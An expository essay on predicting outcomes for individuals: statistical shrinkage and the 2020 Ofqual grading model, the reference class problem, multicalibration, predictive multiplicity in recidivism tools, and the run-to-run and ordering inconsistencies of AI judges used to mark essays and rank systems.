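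The cap gave Clemente and Alvis much better predictions and the other five worse ones. Munson's prediction already had the largest error, and the cap made it larger. He was a good hitter who had started badly, so he needed more shrinkage, while Clemente needed less. No one could tell from the first 45 attempts which of them had a misleading record. A cap improves predictions for people who really are exceptional but worsens them for people who only look exceptional because of luck.

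Statisticians are still working on what *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) calls the "Clemente problem". The usual method assumes that players' abilities follow a normal distribution, which makes very good and very bad players rare. Pericchi and Perez replace it with distributions in which extreme players are more common, so an extreme record is stronger evidence of extreme ability. One of their models predicted .314 for Clemente and had a total squared error 5% lower than the usual method's. But the model with the lowest total error, 7% below the usual method's, predicted only .291 for him. Even among methods designed for exceptional cases, the one with the lowest total error may barely improve the prediction for a particular person.

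Wales's guarantee based on AS grades in 2020 worked somewhat like a cap, though only in one direction.

### The weighting Ofqual did not use

Estimates based on less data should also be shrunk more. Efron and Morris showed this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest recorded rate, 29% above what its residents' ages would suggest, had very imprecise data. Shrinkage reduced its figure to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city with the next-highest rate had much better data, and its figure fell only from 21% to 19%.

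The smoother rule that Ofqual rejected in 2020, which it credited to a researcher named Benton, was of this kind. At each grade, it combined the share of students that the model predicted, P, with the share according to the teachers, f:

P′ = (H × P + 6 × f) / (H + 6)

where H is again the measure of entry size. The weight on the model, H/(H + 6), works like the reliability in Kelley's formula. It is 0.5 when H is 6 and 0.8 when H is 24. The model's prediction takes the place of the observed score, and the teachers' grades take the place of the group mean.

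This makes sense for predicting a whole class, because the statistics become more reliable as the numbers grow. For an individual student, however, her teachers are the better source, because they have seen her work and the statistics mostly describe other people. Yet the rule gives the teachers less weight as the numbers grow, even if they know her just as well.

In one of Ofqual's illustrations, the model predicts that 50% of students will reach a grade and the teachers say 80%. The unused rule and the adopted one, which gave the teachers no weight once H reached 15, then produce these results:

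| H | Teachers' weight, unused rule | Predicted share | Teachers' weight, adopted rule | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 66% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 38% | 61% | 50% | 65% |
| 15 | 29% | 59% | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | 17% | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 11% | 53% | 0% | 50% |

Ofqual acknowledged that the unused rule was "more theoretically grounded". It also considered using that rule for small entries and the statistics alone for larger ones, but this would have treated schools just above and just below the cutoff very differently.

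There is a good argument for giving the teachers no weight in large classes. Shrinkage deals well with random errors, which tend to cancel out in a large class, but a school's generosity does not. Under the unused rule, generous schools would have kept a very small advantage at every class size. In a class of 35 with an H of 50, even teachers as generous as those in the illustration would have gained only about one extra student at that grade.

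The benefit to exceptional students might have been just as small. Suppose the model predicted 0.36 of an A* for a class of 20, and the teachers gave an A* only to the outstanding student. With an H of 30, the unused rule would have raised the prediction to just under 0.5, which still rounds to zero. If the teachers had also given a classmate an A*, the prediction would have been 0.63, and the outstanding student would have received the class's one A*.

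## Do data fix one correct prediction for each person?

Anyone who uses shrinkage has to choose a group, and the choice can change the prediction a lot. The outstanding student at a school with a weak record belonged to two groups: students nationally with top GCSEs, more than a third of whom got an A*, and students at her school, none of whom had got one in three years. No past students belonged to both groups, so she couldn't be compared with them, which would have been the obvious solution.

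### One person, many groups

A person's estimated probability depends on which group of similar cases, or reference class, the forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate among women of her age, among those who also have her blood pressure, or among those who also share her weight, job and marital status. Each group gives a different figure. If the insurer used everything it knew about Alice, too few people would match her to measure a rate.

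The problem remains even with unlimited data. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers a student called Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl has failed 10% of his many other exams, and 40% of the other students failed statistics. Someone who knew only Karl's record could reasonably put his risk of failing at 10%, and someone who knew only the statistics results could reasonably say 40%. A better estimate would use everyone's results in every exam to work out how able Karl is and how hard the statistics exam is. Dawid notes that this is possible in principle but needs advanced mathematics.

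Even if Karl could resit statistics forever, the record of his results might not show his risk of failing the first exam. Suppose each failure lowers his confidence and each pass raises it. Dawid models this with an urn containing one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of failing the first exam is 50%, but the long-run failure rate could settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, depending on the luck of the early attempts.

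### What an individual probability could mean

Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by an individual's risk. Dawid compares several meanings of probability, some of which describe groups and some individuals. If someone says that Karl has a 30% chance of failing, they could mean any of these:

| Meaning | What the 30% describes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerative | The share of a particular group who failed | Karl belongs to many groups |
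| Frequency | The share of failures in an endless run of identical trials | No such run exists |
| Propensity or chance | A tendency in Karl's own situation, as arsenic has a tendency to kill | Nobody knows how to measure it without using frequencies |
| Personal | The odds at which someone would bet on his failing | People with different information offer different odds |
| Logical | How strongly the evidence supports his failing | There is no routine way to calculate it |
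| Metaphysical | The share of possible worlds in which he fails | We can observe only one world |

People can easily mistake a group's rate for one person's risk. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk was different for each woman. Dawid thinks the number came from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a rate for a group, but she presented it as her own risk.

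A forecaster can reasonably apply a group's rate to one of its members if they know nothing that sets that member apart. Statisticians call such cases *exchangeable*. Whether cases are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows. A stranger could use the class's failure rate as Karl's chance of failing, but a tutor who knows he is unusually bright could not.

More information would fix one correct prediction for each person if the rate levelled off as the description of the person became more detailed. Dawid sees little evidence that this happens, and it would be hard to check, because the group of people who match the description shrinks until only one is left. Enough detail might even make the outcome certain, so that Karl's risk would be either 0 or 100%, just as the exact movements of a thumb and a coin might determine how the coin lands.

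Putting a wide margin of error around an individual's risk does not help either. In 2007, Hart and colleagues calculated a margin of 12% to 99% for a single deal of a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. Dawid rejects this calculation because the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, and the chance of winning is still 75%.

Dawid starts instead with a forecaster who gives each case a probability, and asks what would show the forecasts to be wrong. In his strictest test, the forecasts must be calibrated in every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. If two forecasters with the same information both pass, their forecasts must converge in the long run.

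This almost amounts to one correct forecast for each case, but only over an endless sequence of cases. A forecaster could change the forecasts for a thousand people and still pass, because a thousand cases don't affect the result over an endless sequence. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass. The forecasts are also correct only relative to the information used to make them. With more information, people who had all been given a 40% chance would get different forecasts that averaged 40%.

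Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, but he would still make forecasts. He would state the odds at which he would bet and let others judge him by how well his forecasts matched the outcomes of many cases. He also suggests that the law could specify which characteristics a forecaster should use. Those forecasts would be less informative but easier to check, and a person could appeal on the grounds that a forecast left out something relevant. Under the original rules in 2020, students in England could not appeal on those grounds.

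### Calibration over many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a test of this kind that works with limited data. They were concerned about a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its forecasts are calibrated for the community but too low for the members who are likely to repay.

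*Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, and the list can be very long. It might include every group that someone could define by combining four attributes, for example. Let x_i be the forecast for person i and p_i the true probability. For a group S and a forecast value v, let S_v be the members of S whose forecast is v. The forecasts are calibrated on S to within α if, for every v,

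|v − average of p_i over S_v| ≤ α

apart from a small allowance for values that few people receive. They are multicalibrated if this holds for every group on the list.

The method for producing such forecasts repeatedly corrects the ones it already has:

1. Start with any set of forecasts.
2. For each group on the list, take the members who received the same forecast and find how often the outcome happened among them.
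3. If the forecast is off by more than α, move it to the observed rate for those members.
4. Repeat until no group on the list needs a correction.

Suppose two schools have 200 students each, and half the students at each school have high GCSE results. At the first school, 90 of the 100 students with high GCSEs deserve an A, and so do 50 of the other 100. At the second school, 50 of those with high GCSEs deserve an A, and so do 10 of the others. The list contains four groups: students at the first school, students at the second, students with high GCSEs, and students with low GCSEs.

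A forecast of 50% for everyone is right overall but wrong for both schools, so the method changes it to 70% at the first school and 30% at the second. Among students with a 70% forecast, 90% of those with high GCSEs deserve an A, so the method raises their forecast to 90%. After similar corrections for the others, the forecasts are 90% and 50% at the first school and 50% and 10% at the second. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21 after the school corrections and to 0.17 after the GCSE corrections.

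Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of people it affects multiplied by the square of the gap it closes. The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. This is also why multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing model can be made multicalibrated with an increase in squared error of less than 6α, and large corrections make it more accurate.

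It does need a lot of data, however. A real forecaster has only a sample of outcomes, and chooses each correction after seeing the results of the previous ones, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with techniques from data privacy, which limit how much the result can depend on any one person's data. The sample they need is proportional to

log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

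where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. But if α and γ are both 0.1, it is already 10 million times log|C|, before any constants. This is a guarantee for the worst case, so far less data may be enough in practice. Computing time is a separate problem, since it grows in proportion to the number of groups unless the groups have a structure that the method can exploit.

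Multicalibration protects only groups that someone could have identified from the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecaster gives the other city a 20% chance on each day, and it rains on two. The mayor of the rainier city complains that her two sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but had a much worse forecast. Her complaint is unreasonable if nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

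A strong student at a weak school may have a better case than the mayor. Her GCSEs and classwork can show that she differs from her classmates, even if the model doesn't use them to predict her own grade. A model can be multicalibrated on its data and still not account for something her teacher could see.

Multicalibration does not lead to a unique set of forecasts either. Roth and colleagues note that two models can both be calibrated on each of a long list of groups and still disagree about many individuals.

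### Why nobody can certify every forecast

A perfect guarantee would cover each person separately. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) studied this for numerical outcomes such as exam marks, where a forecast assigns probabilities to the possible marks. A forecast is individually calibrated if the person's mark has a 10% chance of falling below the forecast's 10% point, a 50% chance of falling below its median, and so on.

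For an ordinary forecaster, one that always gives the same forecast for the same information, individual calibration means getting each person's true distribution exactly right. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite sample can establish that a forecaster has done so. For any test that a forecaster sometimes passes, there is another possible world in which the same forecaster is badly calibrated for individuals and passes at least as often. So no method of training such a forecaster can guarantee individual calibration either.

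Data usually don't fix one correct prediction for each person, because each person usually appears in the data only once. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God chose half the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on only those days. Records of past rain look the same in both worlds, but the correct forecast for tomorrow is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

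Randomised forecasts avoid this result. Suppose Karl is certain to get 62 marks. A randomised forecaster could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it as the forecast probability that Karl gets 62 marks or fewer. If it drew 0.3, the forecast would give a 30% chance. Over many draws, 62 falls below the forecast's median half the time, as individual calibration requires.

But a forecaster can achieve this without knowing anything about Karl. After drawing 0.3, it could give a 30% chance of a mark close to 0 and a 70% chance of a mark close to 100. The forecast then gives a 30% chance of 62 marks or fewer, as it would for nearly any other mark. To be useful, forecasts must also be *sharp*, meaning they concentrate on marks close to the real one. Zhao and colleagues therefore train their models on a weighted mix of the two aims. When they predicted crime rates in different communities,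 putting more weight on individual calibration improved calibration in the worst-affected groups but almost always made the forecasts less sharp.

They also simulated a bank that lends based on predicted creditworthiness. With ordinary applicants, the bank earned less using randomised forecasts than standard ones. The randomised forecasts did better when applicants knew whom the bank overrated and applied accordingly, because the randomness made the bank's mistakes hard to exploit.

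This is a good reason for a bank to randomise, but it does not help a student who wants a grade that someone can justify to her. Her forecast is arbitrary because it would change if the forecaster drew another number. Averaging many draws would remove the randomness, but also the individual calibration.

A similar limit applies to forecasts that give a range, such as 55 to 70 marks. A method whose ranges contain the right mark 90% of the time could still be wrong every time for one kind of student, if that kind makes up a tenth of all students. Zhao and colleagues report that Vovk (2012) and Barber and colleagues (2019) showed that a method that could always guarantee 90% accuracy for each student separately would have to give impractically wide ranges. A range of 0 to 100 marks, for example, would always be right but would be useless to the student. Barber and colleagues instead developed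 guarantees for groups.

### Equally good models that disagree

If the data do not determine each person's forecast, a designer may find several models that are equally accurate but give the same person different results. This is *predictive multiplicity*. Researchers measure it in several ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people about whom at least two of the models disagree.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the designer replaced the chosen model with one of its competitors.
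- *Self-consistency* is the chance that two models picked at random agree about a person. It can be averaged over everyone.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same problem. Suppose that each model judges 90 of 100 students correctly, as in the earlier example of two models:

| Models | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Average self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models, different mistakes | 20% | 20% | 80% |
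| 3 models, different mistakes | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 models, different mistakes | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 models, same mistakes | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose each of ten models is wrong about a different ten of 100 students. Every student then gets a wrong prediction from one model, so ambiguity is 100%, but any two models agree about 80 students. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models and how the designer found them.

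Marx, Calmon and Ustun drew attention to the problem in 2020 with a study of predictive multiplicity in classification. They and later researchers found a lot of disagreement between similarly accurate models on standard test datasets, including data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a newer study, found much less. It used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo trained simple scoring models on about 10,000 releases to predict who would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They found 78 models that were almost as accurate as their best one and had similar error rates for different groups, and tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019.

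Two models picked at random made the same prediction about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The predictions matched this often even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts. They differed mostly for people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

To see how much worse it could have been, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest possible agreement for any set of models. If r of K models misjudge a person, r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree about that person. Average agreement is lowest when the models spread their mistakes as evenly as possible over everyone. If K models have an average error rate of L, and μ = KL is a whole number, average self-consistency is at least

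1 − μ(K − μ) / [K(K − 1)/2]

and there is a small correction when μ is not whole. For ten models with an error rate of 10%, this gives the 80% in the table. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the study's basic scoring models on the test data, the minimum is about 54%. The observed figure of 91% was far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

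Agreement among the models suggests that a prediction isn't arbitrary, but not that it is accurate, since all 78 models can be wrong about the same person. The models disagreed about some 30% of people, roughly 560 of those tested, for whom the choice of model could matter. Singh and Castillo point out that their search did not cover every acceptable model, so another might have disagreed even where all 78 agreed. Their results come from one prison system and one simple type of model.

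### How fairness requirements affect disagreement

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the disagreement. Each model had to have similar error rates across groups, and a worse record could never lower someone's risk score. Fewer models can meet these requirements, so those that do seem likely to agree more.

Conversely, a fairness requirement can create a tie between models where there was none. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0 is more accurate than any other. The paper measures unfairness as the average of two gaps between two social groups, one in their rates of correct acceptances and the other in their rates of mistaken acceptances. At a threshold of 0, this average is 0.15. If the designer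 allows no more than 0.1, the threshold has to move, and two of the allowed thresholds tie for the lowest error. People with scores between them are accepted under one and refused under the other.

A new requirement can rule out the single best model and leave several others tied for best, even though it can't add models to a fixed list.

Long and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained models to predict student performance, varying only the random numbers used to start the training. The models mostly agreed. After the researchers applied a standard method for reducing unfairness, predictions were still consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they were "comparable to a coin flip". In data from Brazil's college entrance exam, fairness methods cut the average gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. A designer who checked only those two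 figures would have missed that, with two of the methods, scores varied much more than before for half the students.

Long and colleagues prove that a set of models can be equally accurate for every group and still have the worst possible ambiguity, like the ten models in the table whose mistakes never overlap. But fairness methods do not always increase disagreement. One method tested on the Brazilian data produced models that agreed on 90% of the students. The effect depends on the method and the data, so a designer has to measure it. Long and colleagues recommend averaging many models to reduce disagreement.

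### Reconciling two models

A designer with two equally accurate models does not have to pick one arbitrarily. Roth and colleagues show that if two models often disagree by a wide margin, the data can prove at least one of them wrong and help to improve it. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount, ε.
2. Stop if these people make up less than a chosen share of the population, α.
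3. Otherwise, divide them into those to whom model A gives the higher forecast and those to whom model B does.
4. In each of these groups, compare each model's average forecast with how often the outcome happened.
5. Take the worst error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's forecasts for the whole group by the size of the error.
6. Go back to step 1.

Suppose two models forecast the chance that each of 1,000 students deserves an A grade, and they agree about 800 of them. For a first group of 100 students, Model 1 forecasts 70% and Model 2 forecasts 40%. For a second group of 100, Model 1 forecasts 30% and Model 2 forecasts 60%. In fact, 40 students in the first group and 30 in the second deserve an A. The two models have the same Brier score, but Model 1's forecasts were too high for the first group and Model 2's were too high for the second. The procedure lowers Model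 1's forecasts for the first group to 40% and Model 2's for the second group to 30%. Each model's Brier score falls by 0.009, and the models now agree about every student.

This works because two different averages can't both be right. If the models disagree about a share α of people, at least half of those people are in one of the two groups in step 3. The models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least

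(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

or half as much once Roth and colleagues allow for rounding. The scores cannot fall below zero, so the models must eventually agree about nearly everyone.

The data must be new, because the models may already have fitted chance patterns in their training data. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²), however complex the models are. Roth and colleagues call this number remarkably small, but it rises steeply as the required agreement gets stricter. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is 100,000 if α and ε are both 0.1, and 10 billion if both are 0.01. The procedure may need far fewer cases in practice, but a school system could not rely on the guarantee to bring two models within one percentage point of each other for 99% of its students.

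The corrections also make some individual forecasts worse. Of the 100 students whose forecast from model A fell from 70% to 40%, 40 deserved an A, and the original forecast was closer to the truth for them. As with shrinkage, the gains for the others outweighed these losses, so total error fell and the correction was justified.

Reconciliation can also make a model harder to explain. A simple scoring model may gain a list of exceptions for people for whom another model gave a different prediction. Roth and colleagues accept that the corrected model may no longer be of the original type, and argue that restricting the type of model is what allows equally good models to give different predictions. But simplicity can be worth keeping, because a prisoner can check a score that adds points for a few facts, while an exception based on another model's forecasts has no obvious connection to anything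 the prisoner did.

### Who is left over

Roth and colleagues promise that two models will agree, but not that they will be correct. Both models could predict a 50% chance of rain every day until someone offered better forecasts, which the procedure could then use to improve them. They also describe a version in which anyone can challenge a model by naming a group for which its average forecast is wrong. The model has to change if the group and the error are both large enough. A student who challenged only her own forecast would fail, because a group of one is too small.

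Two models whose forecasts closely agree can also lead to different decisions. If one gives a student a 49.5% chance, the other gives her 50.5%, and the pass mark is 50%, she fails under the first model and passes under the second.

A few people will still get very different forecasts. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, and two models whose forecasts agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people but not for him. They can't tell which of Kasey's forecasts is right. But they argue that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or use the forecast that is better for Kasey.

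Singh and Castillo tested the more generous option on their 78 models, giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of them. Compared with their basic scoring models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy improved from 65% to 71%, partly because most people in the test did not reoffend, so predicting that someone would not reoffend was usually right.

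Giving every borderline applicant the most favorable available forecast is harder when they compete for a fixed number of places. If a university has 40 places, more than 40 applicants may qualify this way, and it would then have to turn some of them away on other grounds.

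## How reliable is an AI evaluator on a single case?

The strongest objection to England's 2020 calculated grades was that the model used none of a student's own work. That objection doesn't apply to an AI evaluator, which scores the work itself, whether an essay or an answer from another AI system. But the score can still depend on things unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a random draw inside the software or which of two answers comes first. Developers usually test evaluators by averaging over many cases, which can hide such faults.

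### How software arrives at a score

Automated essay marking is much older than chatbots. In the classical design, programmers choose measurable features of an essay, such as its length, its spelling mistakes and its range of vocabulary. The software then finds the weights that best reproduce the marks examiners gave to a set of earlier essays:

score = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + …

Here each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, compares this design with three newer ones:

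| Type of marker | Same answer always gets the same mark | Experts can fully interpret how it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen features, weights fitted to marked answers | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | Yes | No |
| Language model with extra training on marked answers | Not necessarily | No |
| General language model following written instructions | Not necessarily | No |

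Most research on essay marking uses pieces of about 300 words and scores them on writing quality rather than content, so an A level history essay is a harder test for an AI evaluator.

Developers call a general language model a judge when they use it to evaluate work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the process as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is everything supplied with it, such as the question and the marking criteria, and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict can be a score for one answer or a choice between two, with ties allowed. Companies use these verdicts to compare AI systems, filter training data and train new models.

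A language model writes its verdict as text, usually by drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations. Suppose it gives one essay a 55% chance of a mark of 6 and a 45% chance of a 7. Two runs will disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). A developer can switch off the random draw, and the essay will get a 6 every time. But the model still gives the two marks nearly equal probabilities, so a slightly different instruction might produce a 7 every time.

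### What the validation figures measure

To validate a marker, developers compare its marks with human ones. The mean difference shows whether it is generous or strict overall. Correlation shows whether the work that gets high marks from people also gets high marks from the software, and ignores generosity. *Weighted kappa* combines the two:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (average squared difference expected if the marks were paired at random)

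Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the size of each disagreement, so a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

When the aim is to rank AI systems, researchers often score the judge with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs of systems the judge puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

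The pair of judges with the highest correlation may not have the closest average scores. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared three judges on the same answers. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation, 0.895, but DeepSeek v3.2's scores were 0.122 lower on average. DeepSeek v3.2 and the older DeepSeek R1 had almost identical average scores but a lower correlation, 0.820.

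An evaluator that is too strict is easy to fix by rescaling. In this made-up example, an AI marker is too harsh and uses too narrow a range. Doubling its marks and subtracting 4 gives exactly the same spread as the examiner's:

| Script | Examiner | AI marker | AI marker, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
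| 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Mean | 13 | 8.5 | 13 |
| Correlation with examiner | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Weighted kappa with examiner | – | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Rescaling removes the mean difference and triples weighted kappa, but it leaves the scripts in the same order. If an A starts at 16, the examiner gives As to scripts 1 and 2, while the rescaled marker gives them to scripts 2 and 3, so the best script does not get one. Any rescaling that keeps higher marks higher has this limit, so a developer who reports agreement after rescaling should also report the correlation.

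Even a high correlation with examiners does not show that the marker rewards the right things. If good essays in the test set tend to be long, a marker could agree with examiners by rewarding length, and then fail a student who writes concisely. Williamson therefore does not treat agreement with human marks as enough evidence on its own. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human judgments for each task before using it, since a judge that does well on one task may do badly on another.

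### The same judge, run twice

A student whose essay got a 6 might ask whether it would get a 6 again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested whether AI judges repeat their judgments by running three language models three times each on the same material, with the same instructions and settings. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. In another, from the MT-Bench benchmark, they compared conversations from two chatbots and either chose the better one or called a tie.

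Haldar and Hockenmaier measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. The correction matters when one label is very common, because two markers who each pass 95% of scripts at random will still agree on about 90.5% of them. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8.

| Judge | Alpha between runs, summaries | Alpha between runs, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, single run | Majority of three runs | Random draw off |
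|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.)

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. But its accuracy on summaries varied by just 0.3 percentage points or so between runs, so anyone who looked at accuracy alone would have thought it very stable.

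Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off the random draw makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because each drop is no bigger than the normal variation between runs. The gain from a majority vote, between 1.2 and 2.5 points, is more convincing.

Voting helps least, though, when two scores are almost equally likely, which is also when a rerun is most likely to change the result. If an essay has a 55% chance of a 6 and a 45% chance of a 7, the majority of three runs gives a 6 only 57% of the time. Even with 101 runs, the essay would get a 7 about one time in six.

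These three judges are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer judges may well be steadier. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same problem in a wider test. It had 12 judges, three of them built for judging, rate answers to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings for each answer. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Bunching makes it harder to match a distribution, because if 60 answers all get 9 out of 10 and only 40 can have an A, the scores can't be used to choose which 40.

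*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In its tests, a leading company's models checked AI agents' work, and rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed the total number of passes by at most one. This suggests that the total is stable, but it does not show that the same cases passed each time.

### Answer order and wording

An automated judge that compares two answers can change its verdict when their order is swapped. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested early judges this way, and only GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders more than 60% of the time. Those models have since been replaced, but newer judges have the same bias. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias was not due to chance and that it depended strongly on how far apart the two answers were in quality. *Robust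 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists answer position among judges' systematic errors, along with sensitivity to the wording of the instructions.

When an AI judge compares answers from two systems, developers can randomize the order of the answers, which is fair to both systems on average. Suppose that for 30 of 100 questions the judge always picks whichever answer comes first. Each system then wins about 15 of these, so neither gains an advantage, but the random order decides all 30 verdicts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict flips, either declaring a tie or asking a person. This reveals which verdicts depended on the order, but not a bias that works the same way in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

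An AI judge's verdict can also depend on whether it scores answers separately or compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that give one answer the higher score but choose the other in a direct comparison. Some judges also produce circular results, in which answer X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. If two of these answers are compared first and the winner then faces the third, the third wins, so the outcome depends on the order of the comparisons.

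### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Most users of language-model judges want to know which AI system is better overall, and for that purpose many wrong verdicts may not matter. Suppose system A gives the better answer to 600 of 1,000 questions and system B to the other 400. A judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever system wrote it. On average, A wins 600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.3 = 540 comparisons. The chance that A comes out ahead is over 99%, even though about 300 verdicts are wrong.

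This works only because the errors affect both systems equally. If the judge favours B's style, it might correctly judge 60% of the 600 questions that A should win and 85% of the 400 that B should win. It would still be right 70% of the time (360 + 340 = 700), but A would win only 360 + 60 = 420 comparisons. B would therefore rank first, and adding more questions would make this wrong ranking more certain.

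Earlier tests checked AI judges on individual answers without regard to which system had written them, so they could not detect a bias for or against a particular system. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that adds up a judge's scores for each system and compares the resulting ranking with one based on human preferences. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that a judge's accuracy on single answers does not always predict how well it ranks systems.

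A judge that treats every system alike can still rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that equal treatment is enough to recover the ranking if answers are either right or wrong, but not if there are three or more possible scores. Suppose a judge wrongly gives 2 points to every answer worth 1 and scores all the others correctly. One system's answers are always worth 1 point. Another's are worth 2 points on 60% of questions and 0 on the rest, an average of 1.2. The judge gives the first system an average of 2 and the second 1.2, so it ranks the weaker system higher.

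Real judges can make errors this large. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) studied search systems that rank documents by relevance. Some used language models, and others were artificial "oracle" rankers that the researchers had degraded by controlled amounts. Human assessments placed a selected group of the oracle rankers above all the language-model systems, but the language-model judges placed all of those systems above those oracle rankers.

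*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the most recent large test, used current models and set its standards in advance. Five judges, including Claude Opus and Sonnet, assessed 4,000 "battles", each between answers from two of nine AI systems. The researchers compared the verdicts with human votes on the same battles. Agreement on individual battles was low, with a median kappa of 0.217. If the two answers won equally often and there were no ties, a judge with that kappa would agree with the human vote about 61% of the time.

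The rankings were better, but uneven. With nine systems there are 36 pairs to put in order, and the values of Kendall's tau translate into these numbers of errors:

| Judge or panel | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Two best judges | 0.889 | 2 each |
| Two middling judges | 0.667 | 6 each |
| Worst judge | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.778 | 4 |

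The median judge missed both of the study's thresholds, 0.6 for individual verdicts and 0.8 for rankings. Paying for a stronger model did not help, since two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the human votes better than Opus and Sonnet did. The human votes are a matter of taste, which probably explains some of the low agreement on single battles. Taste is less likely to explain why a judge ranked 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

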